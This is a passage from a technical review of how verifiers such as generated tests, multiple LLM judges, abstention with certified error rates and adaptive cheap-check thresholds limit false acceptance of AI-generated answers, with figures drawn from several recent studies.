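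On a task with a solve rate of 10%, tests with t = 100% and f = 5% give an accuracy ceiling of 69%. Stricter tests that lower f to 1% raise the ceiling to 92%. If these tests also reject a fifth of the correct candidates, the ceiling is still 90%, although the search takes longer.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) examined why added tests rejected agents' patches that the original tests had accepted. In 54.5% of the cases, the new tests used better-chosen inputs. In one Django task, for instance, the original tests checked that valid types of expression worked but not that invalid types failed. In another 40.9%, the new tests checked an operation's behaviour from start to finish. Most of the rest involved objects whose state had already changed, such as a database query that had run before a deletion.

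Generated tests can also be too specific to the reference patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a language model to find tests that depend on details such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrite them to check only whether the issue is resolved. It then generates tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run. The reference patch must still pass after the rewriting, but other correct patches might not. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) addresses this by running generated tests on several correct and several incorrect patches for each issue, which allows estimates of both t and f.

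Running a few tests first can save computation. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that different random subsets of the CodeContests tests had similar false acceptance rates, because wrong programs tended to fail on most inputs. A system could therefore discard most wrong programs after a few tests and run the full suite only on the rest. This would save test runs but not improve accuracy, because the system would still accept the same programs. The programs came from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model's wrong programs would probably pass the first few tests more often.

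### A second oracle with different weaknesses

A program can require two oracles to accept a candidate. If each accepts a wrong candidate with probability f, and r is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong candidates, both accept it with probability

f² + r × f(1 − f)

The same formula holds for correct candidates, with t in place of f. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 language-model judges to check product data for online shops. It measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table uses these values for two oracles that each have t = 90% and f = 10%, on a task with a solve rate of 10%. The table is only an illustration, because *SynthAVE* did not measure the correlation separately for correct and wrong candidates.

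| Oracles that must accept | t | f | t/f | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Two, independent | 81% | 1.0% | 81 | 90% |
| Two, correlation 0.34 | 84% | 4.1% | 21 | 70% |
| Two, correlation 0.53 | 86% | 5.8% | 15 | 62% |

If the two oracles' errors were independent, adding the second would cut false acceptances to a tenth. At the correlations in the last two rows, it cuts them only by about half, and the accuracy ceiling rises by 12 to 20 points instead of 40.

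Some errors remain no matter how many judges a team adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no way of counting the votes could have corrected those errors. Independent errors would have produced less than one item that all nine judges got wrong.

Tests provide different evidence than judges do. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, added partial testing to a panel of seven judges that had rated 3,241 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems without running them. When the judges split 4 to 3, as they did on 16.2% of the programs, the result of running about a fifth of the problem's tests decided the verdict. This raised the share of correct verdicts from 82.44% to 85.62%.

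The partial tests alone were right 87.60% of the time, so ignoring the judges would have been better still. The panel had made 370 of its 569 errors by a margin of at least three votes, which one more vote could not change. A second oracle that is much better than the first should decide most cases instead of only breaking ties. However, the partial tests had an advantage here because they were a subset of the tests that Shu used as the reference check, so they could never reject a program that the reference check accepted.

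### Abstention and its guarantees

Instead of improving the oracle, a program can return fewer answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum for how often it must abstain. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the error share among returned answers must be at most α, the program has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. If 30% of answers are wrong and the target is 5%, this comes to 26%. Only a program that withholds nothing but wrong answers could reach this minimum, so a real one has to withhold more.

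A system needs a measure of uncertainty to decide when to abstain. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) uses the average probability that the model gave to each token, and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated error share within a target. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that when a model is confident in a wrong program, disagreement between different models detects the error better than disagreement among one model's samples.

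A guarantee can be valid but of little use. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) studied methods that use labelled examples to choose a threshold and certify that the error share is below a target. If no threshold qualifies, they issue no certificate and the program accepts nothing. Balaji tested them on school mathematics problems with seven small models, using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model. To certify an error share of 10% with 90% confidence while comparing 20 possible thresholds, the standard method needs at least 51 accepted answers with no errors. For 5% it needs at least 104, which is more labelled problems than four of the models had in total.

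The 90% confidence covers all attempts at certification, including those that end without a certificate. If a method issues certificates only 10% of the time, every certificate could be wrong without violating the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard method issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, though mostly by a small margin. An improved method that fixes the thresholds in advance issued certificates more often. When the target error rate was three-quarters of the model's usual rate, it raised the average share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%.

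Repeated sampling can also invalidate a certificate that limits the share of errors among accepted answers. Balaji set thresholds using single answers from Qwen3-4B and applied them to the highest-scoring of 32 answers. With the scoring method that had worked best on single answers, the error share rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Setting the thresholds on answers that were also the highest-scoring of 32 makes the certificate valid again, but the program then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main cases. Moving to new tasks caused a similar problem. The error share exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 cases where it was easier.

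### Thresholds that adjust during use

A program can keep measuring its oracle's accuracy while it runs. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on the score of an oracle that takes few resources to run. The program accepts candidates above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reference check. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected candidates to the reference check, because it would otherwise never detect mistakes among them.

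If the target for false acceptances is 15%, the upper threshold rises by 0.85 of a step when a reference check finds a wrong candidate above it, and falls by 0.15 of a step when the check finds one below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong candidates score above the threshold. Steps that follow a random check are larger, to make up for similar candidates that went unchecked. The lower threshold adjusts in the same way to limit false rejections.

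On small Sudoku puzzles, where the program checked each digit as the model proposed it, this method solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 reference checks per puzzle, while checking everything solved 44.2% with 5.32. The lightweight oracle alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the lightweight scores were less decisive, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

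Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false acceptance rate stays below the target plus an allowance that shrinks over time, whatever the tasks or the oracle. The main part of the allowance is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq))

where N is the number of wrong candidates so far, q is the lowest rate of random checks, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With q = 10% and δ = 5%, the allowance is about 9 percentage points after 10,000 wrong candidates. Reducing it to one point takes nearly 900,000. The method can therefore guarantee a rate of 20%, but not the rates well below 1% that hard tasks require.

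*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* extends the method to several cheap oracles, and the extended method learns which one to use as the tasks change. The trial used two small Qwen models as the cheap oracles, GPT-4o-mini as the generator, and a target of 20% for both kinds of error.

| Tasks | f, smaller model alone | f, larger model alone | f, combined method | Problems solved, better single model | Problems solved, combined method |
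|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| Zebra Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 75.0% | 85.5% |
| TriviaQA | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 93.8% | 96.7% |

The combined method also had the lowest total checking cost on all four sets. But it used the share of the generator's other answers that agreed with the candidate, and the trial does not show how much of the gain came from this extra evidence. On MATH and TriviaQA, GPT-4o served as the reference check, so the true error rates may differ.

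The single models missed the 20% target by a wide margin even though they ran the method of Kiyani and colleagues, presumably because the allowance is still large in runs of at most 3,000 candidates. The guarantee is also an average over the whole run, so the rate on particular tasks can be much higher, and it limits the false acceptance rate, not the error share. If the program accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, it meets both targets, but on a task with a 10% solve rate, more than two-thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong.
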